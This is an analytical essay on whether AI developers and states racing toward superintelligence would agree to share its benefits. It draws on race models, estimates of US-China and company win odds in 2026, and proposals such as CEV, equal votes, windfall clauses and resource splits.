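Information affects the danger of racing as well as the chance of a deal. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

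A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

The model compares teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Capability can be worth up to 2 points in the first case and up to 1 point in the second, while a team can gain up to 1 point by dropping all its precautions.

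| Case | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability up to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that can't tell whether it is ahead has no particular reason to think that cutting corners will make the difference. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they know everyone's capability, even a strong leader will take risks if its rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous case when enmity between teams is high, but that it can be safer than teams knowing only their own when enmity and the importance of capability are both low.

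The highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their two states choose safety levels in much the same way, but a lead only improves a state's chance of winning. The size of the improvement depends on how *decisive* the race is. A lead of 0.1 points gives a state about a 52 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, about 65 percent at 6, and about 88 percent at 20.

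They find that learning about a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up and the leader can be more careful. States that discover they are close cut back drastically on safety. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. With the settings they use for their main comparison, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous than private knowledge does when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below that. They also find, as Armstrong and colleagues did, that having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

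Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with historical examples. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were making missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. In both cases, accurate news of a large gap might have slowed the race.

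The opposite happened with satellites. The United States gave its satellite program low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite only four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons program secret, and its rivals did not respond by building nuclear weapons of their own.

These cases fit the model but do not test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, and each case has other possible explanations. South Africa's neighbors, for instance, may have had no realistic way to build a bomb.

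A clear gap can make a race safer, but hostility can reverse that effect, because a desperate laggard with little to lose may take the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races with dangerous technology, finds that when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier research in which a larger gap raised the danger when enmity was high and lowered it when enmity was low.

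An equal pact would reduce the danger from information by reducing enmity. If two parties will get half each whoever wins, neither minds losing, so enmity falls to 0 and both models predict full safety whatever the states know. Unequal shares also help. If the winner gets 60 percent and the loser 40, enmity falls from 1 to a third, assuming linear utility. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that reduces the chance of disaster from 75 to 25 percent when capability is worth at most 0.5 points and the teams know nothing about it.

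As with insurance, it is therefore safest for the contenders to agree on shares before they compare capabilities. But a pact may be hard to enforce unless each side can see what the other is building. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also gets in the way of trust.

But contenders can be open about some things and not others. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) suggests that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make competition fiercer around the time advanced AI arrives, while openness about safety methods and goals would probably be beneficial. A project could publish the values it plans to give its AI without revealing how close it is to finishing.

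### What a clear leader still has reason to do

Once a contender has a 99 percent chance of winning, insurance gives it very little reason to share. With square-root utility, it would give up at most 2 percent of the prize to eliminate its remaining risk. In Forethought's example, it would give up about 9 percent. It might reserve a small share for its rivals, but it would have no selfish reason to give everyone equal weight.

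The argument from race reduction depends more on what the rivals can still do. A leader with a weak and fairly friendly rival would gain little from a pact. If the rival was hostile and desperate enough to release an unsafe system, the leader might offer it a good deal even with 99 percent odds of winning, because a catastrophe would make the leader's victory worthless. The offer would only have to be large enough to keep the rival from releasing the system.

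Yudkowsky's argument from impartial advice doesn't depend on the odds. Your advice to someone else about what to build would be the same whether you had a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of building a superintelligence yourself. The leading project can still ask what it would have wanted a rival to do in its place.

As one project pulls ahead, a selfish leader stands to gain less from every project giving everyone equal weight. Suppose that doing so would cost the winner 50 points and give the loser 50. If both sides were sure to do it, a contender with linear utility and even odds of winning would expect to break even, and one that was even slightly risk averse would expect to benefit. With a 99 percent chance of winning, the contender with linear utility would expect to lose 49 points.

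The trailing side might reply that the leader would have agreed to equal weights two years earlier, when nobody knew who would win. The leader could answer that an insurance company doesn't pay out on a policy that a homeowner would have bought but didn't. This is right as an argument about insurance, because the leader ran the risk of losing with no promise of protection.

One project's lead is a weaker objection to Harsanyi and Rawls, because they never claimed that anyone had made the agreement. Their test is what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows who is ahead. Someone who accepts that test has as much reason to give others equal weight with a 99 percent chance of building superintelligence first as with a 50 percent chance, but someone who doesn't care about fairness has no reason to apply it.

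One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 28* predicted that everyone would support Bostrom's common good principle before superintelligence existed, but that a party that gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it, especially with competitors or enemies. The reader proposed that the projects become so closely intertwined early on that none could break away.

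## How uncertain is the race at the end of 2026?

The case for an equal pact is strongest when nobody can tell who will win. At the end of 2026, that is roughly true of the three leading American AI companies, whose models keep overtaking each other. The race between the United States and China is much less uncertain, because American models have stayed ahead for years and the United States has most of the world's AI computing power.

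### The leading companies

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks them on an index that combines nine tests of coding, science, knowledge work and general knowledge. On October 27, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57, and Google's best model had 50. Google took first place the next day with Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By November 17, Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2, and a new version of OpenAI's Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, third.

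The leading models from the three companies then scored 65, 62 and 61 points. These gaps are smaller than the gain from a single release. Carbon scored 9 points more than the model Google had introduced four weeks earlier, and the new Astra scored 5 more than the old one.

A company can also recover quickly, as Google did this year. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), Google's best model shared first place with models from OpenAI and Anthropic in April. The other two companies then pulled ahead, and Google took about half a year to regain first place.

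The order also depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. When Artificial Analysis introduced its current index in October, six models from five companies, including Moonshot AI in China, each led at least one of its nine tests. Scores also depend on how much the tester spends. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, which cost a tenth as much.

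Computing power doesn't determine which company is ahead either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. It thinks Anthropic had much less at the end of 2025, though probably more than a million chips' worth. Yet Anthropic's models have ranked above OpenAI's for much of the autumn. Google owns more AI computing power than any other company, but its AI laboratory gets only part of it. Google rents some of the rest to competitors, so their chances depend partly on its business decisions.

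This evidence makes it hard to argue that any of the three has much more than half of their combined chance of winning.

### The United States and China

Estimates of China's lag differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, which it called the lowest on record.

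The gap looks much bigger when measured in months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some were not public. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest, but on a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Two models can therefore be close on average and still differ greatly on harder or less familiar tasks.

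Changing the tests had a similar effect on Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, which relied more on tests with private questions or answers.

Most other estimates fall between four months and a year. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones since 2023 by an average of seven months and a range of four to 14 months. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

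Chinese models trail American ones by only a short time, but the lag has persisted. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each held or shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index this year. To win, a Chinese company would have to take the lead, which none has yet done.

The difference in computing power is larger. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had about 10 percent of the computing power but 18 percent of the chips, many of which were less powerful models, partly because of American export controls. In August, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counted three Chinese data centers among the 60 largest.

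If the odds of winning were proportional to computing power, the United States would have nearly 90 percent of the two countries' combined chance. That is probably too high, since Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer resources. A longer race would also give China more time to improve its own chips. A range of about 65 to 90 percent for the United States seems reasonable, though this is a judgment.

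Public forecasts do little to narrow the range. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake American labs on a major leaderboard, but it gives no probability. Leading a leaderboard is also a much smaller achievement than building superintelligence first.

The contenders make public claims about their models, not about their odds of winning. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it in July, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported that the model was well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the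 American models.

A Chinese official who trusted the developers' results and an American official who trusted CAISI's could disagree in good faith about the odds, which would make it harder to agree on terms.

### Why a ranking is weak evidence of win odds

Rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place when only selected users had access to it. A company that seems to be four points behind may already have a better unreleased model.

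Rankings also show only who is ahead today, and the odds of winning depend on who is ahead when superintelligence is close. A small lead could become a large one if AI takes over much of AI research. Suppose a company's research becomes ten times faster once its models reach a certain level, and a rival reaches that level four months later. By then, the leader will have made 40 months of progress at the old pace.

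This possibility makes the winner among the American companies hard to predict, because any of them might be slightly ahead at the crucial time. But it could make China's short, persistent lag decisive. Companies with more computing power could also run more AI researchers at once, which would favor the United States. TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese analysis from early December, argues that AI improving itself is already changing the logic of the race, and that China needs a self-sufficient research system.

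Some of China's recent progress may also depend on access to American models. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the American think tank SCSP, repeats Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese companies obtained more than 44 million exchanges with its Claude models. SCSP acknowledges that benchmarks can't separate gains due to distillation from gains due to Chinese engineering. Distillation helps a follower stay close, but it is less useful for overtaking the model being copied. If American companies block it, the gap between American and Chinese models could grow.

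Governments could change the odds more abruptly. Winning here includes being able to impose one's own values, so a company's lead does little for its founders if the state takes over the project before it finishes. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than building the most advanced models, so a government that could redirect some of it might quickly turn a trailing project into the leading one.

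There may also be no single winner. Suppose that the United States has a 60 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, China has a 10 percent chance, and otherwise they end up with 60 and 40 percent of the world's resources, respectively. If each side's utility is the square root of its share, the United States would need at least 69 percent of the total to give up racing, and China would need at least 8 percent. If a shared outcome were impossible and the odds between them stayed at six to one, these minimums would be 73 and 2 percent. The possibility of a shared outcome therefore strengthens China's position a little, but the United States would still refuse an equal split.

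### Which contenders would accept equal shares?

A contender accepts an equal share if its chance of winning is below its acceptance threshold. A pact among only some of the contenders takes effect only if one of its members wins, so each member instead compares its threshold with its own chance of winning divided by the group's combined chance.

Suppose that the three leading American companies have a 30, 25 and 25 percent chance of winning, and that two Chinese companies have 10 percent each. These numbers are invented, but they fit the evidence above. If the three American companies agree to share equally, each has an 80 percent chance of getting a third of the prize. With square-root utility, this gives each an expected utility of about 0.46, compared with 0.30 for the favorite if it races.

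The favorite would accept the pact even if it were quite overconfident. With square-root utility, each of the three companies would sign as long as it thought it had no more than about 58 percent of their combined chance of winning. Each could believe it had half of that chance and still prefer the pact. But a company with linear utility would refuse if it thought it had more than a third, so a founder who wants everything could prevent a deal.

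A pact between one American company and one Chinese company is less attractive to the American side. It would give the favorite a 40 percent chance of getting half the prize, which is worth 0.28. The favorite would rather race, because the Chinese company adds too little to the chance that one of the two will win. But the same favorite would accept a fifth of the prize in a pact of all five companies, because a guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45.

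For the two countries, the answer depends heavily on attitudes to risk and on how dangerous racing is. The table gives the smallest share of the prize that the United States would accept instead of racing. The third column assumes, as in the earlier example, that a pact would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 10 percent, and that a catastrophe is no worse than losing.

| US win odds | Square-root utility | Square-root utility, and a pact makes catastrophe less likely | Logarithmic utility (Forethought's example) |
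|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 42% | 26% | 4% |
| 75% | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| 85% | 72% | 44% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% | 49% | 40% |

China would accept half in every one of these cases, so a deal depends on the United States. With logarithmic utility, the United States would accept too. With square-root utility, it would accept only if its odds of winning were near the bottom of the range or the pact made the race much safer. With linear utility, it would always refuse if the pact made no difference to safety.

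Disagreement about the odds would leave less to share. Suppose the United States puts its own chance of winning at 85 percent and China puts its own at 40 percent. With square-root utility, the United States would need at least 72 percent of the prize to accept a deal and China at least 16 percent, so they could still make a deal, but not an equal one. The remaining 12 percent is less than half of what would remain if China accepted the American estimate.

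A government takeover would make an equal pact harder to reach. The leading American company in the example has a 30 percent chance of winning, so it has good reason to want equal shares for all five companies. If the US government took control of all three American companies, it would have an 80 percent chance of winning and would refuse to give China half. Uncertainty about which company will win gives the government no reason to share with China if it expects to control the winner.

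## Who would get an equal weight, and is a weight the same as a share?

In the last example, only the five AI companies have any chance of building superintelligence first, and they employ a tiny fraction of the world's people. If they want insurance against losing, they can agree that each will get a fifth of the prize, whoever wins, and leave everyone else out. A farmer in Kenya has no chance of winning that she could trade for a share, so the agreement insures the companies just as well without her.

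The companies could include her and be no worse off than if they raced. With odds of 30, 25, 25, 10 and 10 percent and square-root utility, they would value guaranteed shares of 9, 6.25, 6.25, 1 and 1 percent as much as racing. These add up to 23.5 percent of the prize, which leaves 76.5 percent that they could give to the rest of the world. But a selfish company would rather split that surplus with the other four, and the insurance argument gives it no reason not to.

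Giving all of humanity equal weight therefore needs more support. Each contender must either prefer one vote per person to racing or have a reason other than insurance to accept equal weight.

### What one vote per person offers a contender

In Forethought's example, two powers with logarithmic utility compete for 10,000 units and divide the total only between themselves. Suppose instead that they agree to count every living person equally, that this gives each person an equal share of the resources, and that each government cares only about its own citizens.

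Americans make up about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so they would get 420 units. That has a utility of 2.62, compared with 4 for winning everything, so the United States would accept if its chance of winning was at most 2.62 / 4, or about 0.66. China has about 17 percent of the world's people, so it would get 1,700 units and accept if its chance of winning was at most about 0.81. The table compares this rule with two that leave out everybody else. The square-root columns assume that the loser of a race gets nothing.

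| Rule | US and Chinese shares | US threshold (logarithmic) | US threshold (square-root) | China's threshold (logarithmic) | China's threshold (square-root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half for each country | 50% and 50% | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| One vote per American or Chinese citizen | 20% and 80% | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| One vote per living person | 4% and 17% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

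With logarithmic utility, both countries would accept one vote per living person if the United States' chance of winning was between 19 and 66 percent. The evidence on the race suggested a chance of about 65 to 90 percent, so the United States would accept only at the very bottom of that range. With square-root utility, no odds would satisfy both countries, because the United States would refuse if its chance was above 20 percent and China would refuse if that chance was below 59 percent.

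A pact that made the race safer would help, but not always enough. If it cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 10 percent, as in the earlier example, the American threshold would rise from 0.66 to 0.84 with logarithmic utility, but only from 0.20 to 0.26 with square-root utility.

Smaller contenders do much worse under an equal vote. With logarithmic utility, a group with 1 percent of the world's people, about the population of Germany, would accept one only if its chance of winning were below 0.50. A laboratory of 5,000 people would get 0.006 units, less than the 1 unit that a loser keeps, so it would refuse an equal vote even if it were certain to lose.

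That last result is partly an artifact of assuming that a defeated laboratory would keep 1 unit, as a defeated great power does, when it would keep less. If the laboratory's staff kept as much as the average American would after an American defeat, their threshold would be about 0.30, which is also the leading company's chance of winning in the example above. But this answer depends on a guess about what a defeated laboratory would keep.

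### When a tiny share is enough

An equal share of a very large total could still be enormous. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that spacecraft could eventually reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. Divided equally among everyone alive today, that is at least 120 million stars each. The laboratory's 5,000 people would have at least 600 billion stars between them, more than most estimates of the number in the whole Milky Way.

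They also give a more ordinary example. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it would give everyone $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. That growth would take only about six doublings.

If people mostly want to live well, a laboratory might accept an equal vote even when it is likely to win the race. Suppose its members, like the government in the earlier example, get 80 percent of their utility from comfortable lives, which an equal share would easily provide, and 20 percent from the share of all resources they control. An equal vote then has a utility of almost exactly 0.80. If losing the race would leave them with nothing, they would accept an equal vote unless their chance of winning was above 80 percent.

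The threshold falls if a rival who wins might provide for them anyway. It is about 0.67 if they think there is an even chance of that, and about 0.29 if they think the chance is 90 percent. If they are certain of it, they have almost nothing to insure against, and they would accept an equal vote only if their chance of winning was less than one in a million.

People this easy to satisfy would also be content with a hundredth of an equal share, so abundance mainly supports the kind of guaranteed minimum that Bostrom and colleagues call *epsilon-magnanimity*. They want a tiny fraction of a vast total to go to goals that need few resources and that few people oppose, such as a basic income for everyone or better treatment of animals. They think that in a very rich world, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are.

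### Giving each party enough not to fight

Yudkowsky defended equal votes in CEV partly as a way to keep AI development from turning into a fight. A commenter on Arbital's page about CEV thought this argument was self-defeating, and asked why each party shouldn't instead get "enough influence to ensure that they have no incentive to defect". An equal vote gives the people whose cooperation matters most a reason to defect, because it takes away most of the influence of nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator.

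The critic also doubted that equal votes for the living are an obvious choice. A rich person might want weight to follow present influence, someone else might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations. A person who became dictator of the world could try to be fair by dividing all resources equally or by leaving everyone's property alone, and people could reasonably object to either. The critic accepted that growth could settle most of this for people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens beyond their own lives, and those wishes compete for the same resources.

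The critic's rule would not have to be very unequal if the United States has a 75 percent chance of winning and logarithmic utility. Giving it 10 percent of the total would be enough to keep it from racing. If everyone else shared the remaining 90 percent equally, each person outside the United States would get about 94 percent of an equal share. But with square-root utility, the United States would need 56 percent, and everyone else would get less than half of an equal share. In both cases, China would still do better than if it raced.

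The same disagreement came up in November 2025 in the comments on *Moral Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. One commenter thought that if the powerful bargained over a value target, heads of state and employees of AI companies would end up with far more than their share. The commenter knew of no bargain that had ever weighed the preferences of everyone in the world equally, and pointed out that even most democracies don't work that way internally.

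Another commenter replied that one vote for each living person is the strongest *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on because it stands out. On this view, any reasonable division is so much better than a fight over world domination that nobody should quibble over the details, and complicated formulas give people more to fight about. Everyone would also want to check the AI's instructions, and simple instructions are easier to check. The first commenter still thought equal weighting was too implausible to be worth discussing as a practical outcome.

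A contender that would do better by racing, as the United States would in most of the cases above, won't agree to equal votes just because they are simple. Two powers that wanted an obvious rule might well choose "half each", which is also simple. Simplicity is a better reason for equal votes once the parties have decided to include everybody, because any other way of counting 8 billion people would need a long argument about who deserves more.

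### Reasons to count people with no power

In sections he added to the Arbital page, Yudkowsky calls "the people who are still alive" a simple boundary that includes everyone in the current political process. He leaves out animals and the dead partly because, unlike living people, they can't protest or withdraw their support from a project whose builders seem to want the world for themselves. The AI would still protect animals or honor the dead if most people's extrapolated wishes favored doing so.

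Some outsiders have bargaining power that their odds of winning don't measure. Suppose five companies agree to keep everything for themselves, which creates a 30 percent chance that angry governments will confiscate it all. If sharing would remove that danger, companies with linear utility would give up as much as 30 percent of the prize, and companies with square-root utility as much as 51 percent.

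Young children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't threaten anyone, but Yudkowsky still includes them. His reasons are that their relatives might take offense, that leaving them out would complicate the boundary of who counts, and that they will live in the future the AI shapes. He also thinks ignoring powerless living people is worse behavior than ignoring the dead.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a girl in Azerbaijan who has a claim because she shares the danger, whether or not she is angry or has any power. They extend her case to a general *Risk Compensation Principle*, under which people who impose a risk on others should arrange compensation for the risk itself rather than wait for the harm, since the victims may be dead by then. Extinction would kill everyone, so the principle seems to call for roughly similar compensation for everyone, though Bostrom and colleagues ask only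 for "some" share of the benefit.

Like the argument from impartial advice, these moral reasons don't depend on the odds, but they persuade only a contender that cares about fairness.

Yudkowsky's proposal gives the builders some extra power, in case most people turn out to want something terrible. He imagines a case where 90 percent of people, even after extrapolation, would happily create artificial people and enslave them. The AI would first work out what everyone wants, then what the project's contributors want, weighted by their contributions. The contributors as a group could accept or reject the first result but not edit it.

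If the contributors rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else. If the contributors rejected that too, the AI would shut down. Such a veto might make equal votes easier for a contender to accept, because it protects the builders from the worst outcomes without letting them ask for more.

An equal vote per person also needs a rule about new people. Bostrom and colleagues point out that digital minds could copy themselves very quickly, and that the copies would probably vote like the original. A society with such minds would have to deny some persons a vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let anyone who could pay for copies buy political power. Counting only the people alive on a certain date avoids this problem, but any digital people created later would depend on the goodwill of those with a vote.

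### Equal weights can produce unequal shares

The calculations so far have treated an equal weight as an equal share of resources, but the two can be very different. An AI with an equal-weight target pursues a single objective combining everyone's wishes and gives each party whatever best serves that objective.

The simplest way to combine two parties' wishes is to add up their utilities. Suppose one party has square-root utility and the other has linear utility, and that each scale runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. If the cautious party gets a share x, the AI maximizes

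√x + (1 − x).

The sum is largest when x is 0.25, so equal weights give the cautious party 25 percent and the linear party 75 percent. Total utility is then 1.25, compared with about 1.21 for an equal split. The AI gives the cautious party resources until one more unit would add more utility for the linear party, which happens early because the cautious party gains less and less from each extra unit.

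At even odds, equal weights give the cautious party 25 percent, the least it would accept. It is then no better off than if it had raced, and the linear party gets the whole benefit of the pact. Under an equal split, the cautious party gets the whole benefit and the linear party gains nothing over racing. If each party thought it had a 60 percent chance of winning the race, the cautious one would accept an equal split but refuse equal weights, and the linear one would do the opposite.

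Adding up utilities doesn't guarantee that everyone gets something. If two parties each have utility linear in their share, every division has the same total, so the AI has no reason to prefer an equal split to giving everything to one side. If both want total victory, so that each one's utility is the square of its share, the total is largest when one of them gets everything.

The result also depends on how the builders put different people's utilities on one scale. If they doubled the cautious party's utilities, its preferences among gambles would stay the same, but the AI would give it a 100 percent share instead of 25 percent. So an agreement to count everyone equally is incomplete until the parties also agree on the scale, and they could disagree about that as fiercely as about shares.

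The essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers one common answer, rescaling everyone's utility to have the same variance. This still favors people with "spiky" preferences, who care enormously about a few outcomes and not at all about the others.

For example, suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, and most people like half of them and dislike the other half. After rescaling, a good and a bad outcome differ by 2 points for each of these people. For a fanatic who cares about only one of the 100, that outcome differs from the rest by about 10 points. If the AI is choosing between that outcome and another, it takes more than five ordinary opponents to outweigh the fanatic. With 10,000 possible outcomes, it would take about 50.

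Counting how strongly people feel can also protect what a minority cares about. Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that people who care deeply about animals shouldn't need to seize control of an AI to protect them. In a very rich world, hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. An equal split of resources would let such a group protect only the animals in its own share.

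### A second kind of ignorance

A single objective has an advantage for rivals who expect their values to prove popular. The earlier thresholds are based on a government getting only its own citizens' share of the weight. But a government may think that many foreigners already agree with its citizens, or would if they knew more.

Suppose the United States expects 60 percent of humanity to prefer something like its own system after extrapolation. One vote per person is then worth about as much to it as 60 percent of the resources. Its threshold rises from 0.66 to about 0.94 with logarithmic utility, and from 0.20 to about 0.77 with square-root utility. China might agree to equal weight because it has the same hope for its own system, though they can't both be right. Yudkowsky's imaginary terrorists accept CEV for a similar reason, since they believe that everyone will eventually see the truth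 of Islam.

Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program his number into an AI, and both would reject a number halfway between. But they might agree to program the AI with sound rules for weighing evidence, since each expects those rules to confirm his own answer. Agreement is easier before the AI has produced a result.

The parties could also lose their agreement by looking at the result too early, as Hirshleifer's farmers could lose their insurance by hearing the forecast. An example on Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build a CEV-based AI, look at its output and are horrified to find that the future contains no glorious deaths in battle. Looking would tempt them to override the result, but if they don't look and have made a mistake in the design, the AI may destroy them.

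### A split, a payment or one shared AI

Agreements about superintelligence differ in what they guarantee and in who makes the later decisions.

| Agreement | What a party can count on | Who decides how to use the resources |
|---|---|---|
| Resource split | A fixed share | Each party, within its own share |
| Windfall clause | Part of a winning firm's extreme profits | The firm, except for the money it gives away |
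| Equal-weight target | A say in one objective, but no fixed share | The AI, on the basis of everyone's wishes |
| "Consensus" AI | Whatever follows from the builders' shared idea of the good | The AI, on the basis of that idea |

A windfall clause comes closest to a pure payment. In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a firm would give away about $488 billion a year by 2060. Divided equally among the roughly 10 billion people likely to be alive then, that would be about $50 each. The money would reach people who had no part in the race, but the firm's owners would still choose what its AI pursued. O'Keefe and colleagues intended the clause as only one of many measures.

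A resource split gives each party control over its own share, which suits people who mainly want insurance. But the parties may neglect things that benefit them both. Suppose two powers each have half a unit of resources, which they can spend on their own projects or on a project that both admire. A power gains 1 from each unit it spends on its own project and 0.6 from each unit that either power spends on the common project. If each spends its half on its own project, each gets 0.5. If both spend everything on the common project, each gets 0.6. But a power that decides alone spends on its own project, because it gains 1 per unit there and only 0.6 per unit on the common project.

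An AI that maximized the sum of their utilities would choose the common project, because each unit spent there is worth 1.2 in total. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* favors spreading power widely because many parties who each care a little about the same thing can together achieve a lot, but only if they can coordinate, for example through taxes. In a world of millions of independent powers, each would leave the common projects to others. So two powers that divided the future would do well to also agree on a common fund.

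In 2004, Yudkowsky asked why an AI shouldn't simply carry out each person's own wishes. He answered that a collective decision can later hand control to individuals, but individuals with separate domains may have no way to change the whole arrangement. The programmers would therefore have to get the rules between individuals right the first time. This is a good reason to start with a single objective if the parties trust it to represent them. A cautious contender that doesn't trust it would rather have a share that no collective decision can take away.

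The "consensus" AI goes further toward a single objective. In a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a forum post that introduced Forethought's paper, one reader suggested that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence aligned to "the good." The reader admitted that this was far outside current politics but thought it was not much less feasible than dividing resources. It would also solve the enforcement problem, since the two powers might need a jointly built AI to enforce any other deal.

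Another reader agreed and added that a civilization with one set of values would be in a stronger position if it ever met aliens. A third reader thought the two powers should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely, and then decide what it should do.

The main difficulty is that "the good" isn't yet a defined target. Two governments that agreed on what was good would have much less to fear from losing to each other. If they disagree, they need a procedure for settling the question. On Arbital, Yudkowsky insists that the builders must give the AI a question it can compute, not just a word like "right." CEV is one such question, and it gives everyone an equal vote. The two governments might instead choose an AI that learned only from their own officials, or one that gave each government half of the say. Any of the three could produce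 a consensus, but the Kenyan farmer would have a vote only under CEV.

### Choosing a dictator by lot

A race that ends in a decisive strategic advantage is effectively a lottery in which the winner decides everything. A contender with a 30 percent chance of winning holds 30 of the 100 tickets. Voting theorists call this procedure a *random dictator*. In every calculation above, it is the alternative to agreement, and each contender compares the pact with its chance of winning.

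If everyone in the world had the same chance of building superintelligence first, equal shares would be the natural way to insure against losing, because almost everyone would rather have a small certain share than one chance in 8 billion of everything. This is close to Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which each person has an equal chance of being anyone. But in the real race, only a few companies and governments have a chance of winning.

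Some designs for CEV deliberately use the random dictator. Bostrom first proposed his *parliamentary model* for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. In it, imaginary delegates bargain as though a random draw would settle the vote, with each proposal's chance proportional to its support, although the real vote is not random. This gives small groups some leverage, because a majority can't be sure of getting its way. The version for CEV gives each person a delegate.

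*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows that this version of CEV, in which delegates vote in a parliament, can give far too much leverage to people who want to hurt others. Cederborg imagines a tiny group of fanatics who believe that everyone else deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for it, because under the rules even a few votes have some chance of success. The other delegates can stop them only by offering something the fanatics like better. If the worst punishment is terrible enough, nearly everyone would rather be sure of a lesser punishment than face a tiny chance of the worst one. The whole parliament then votes for the lesser punishment, which could still be horrific.

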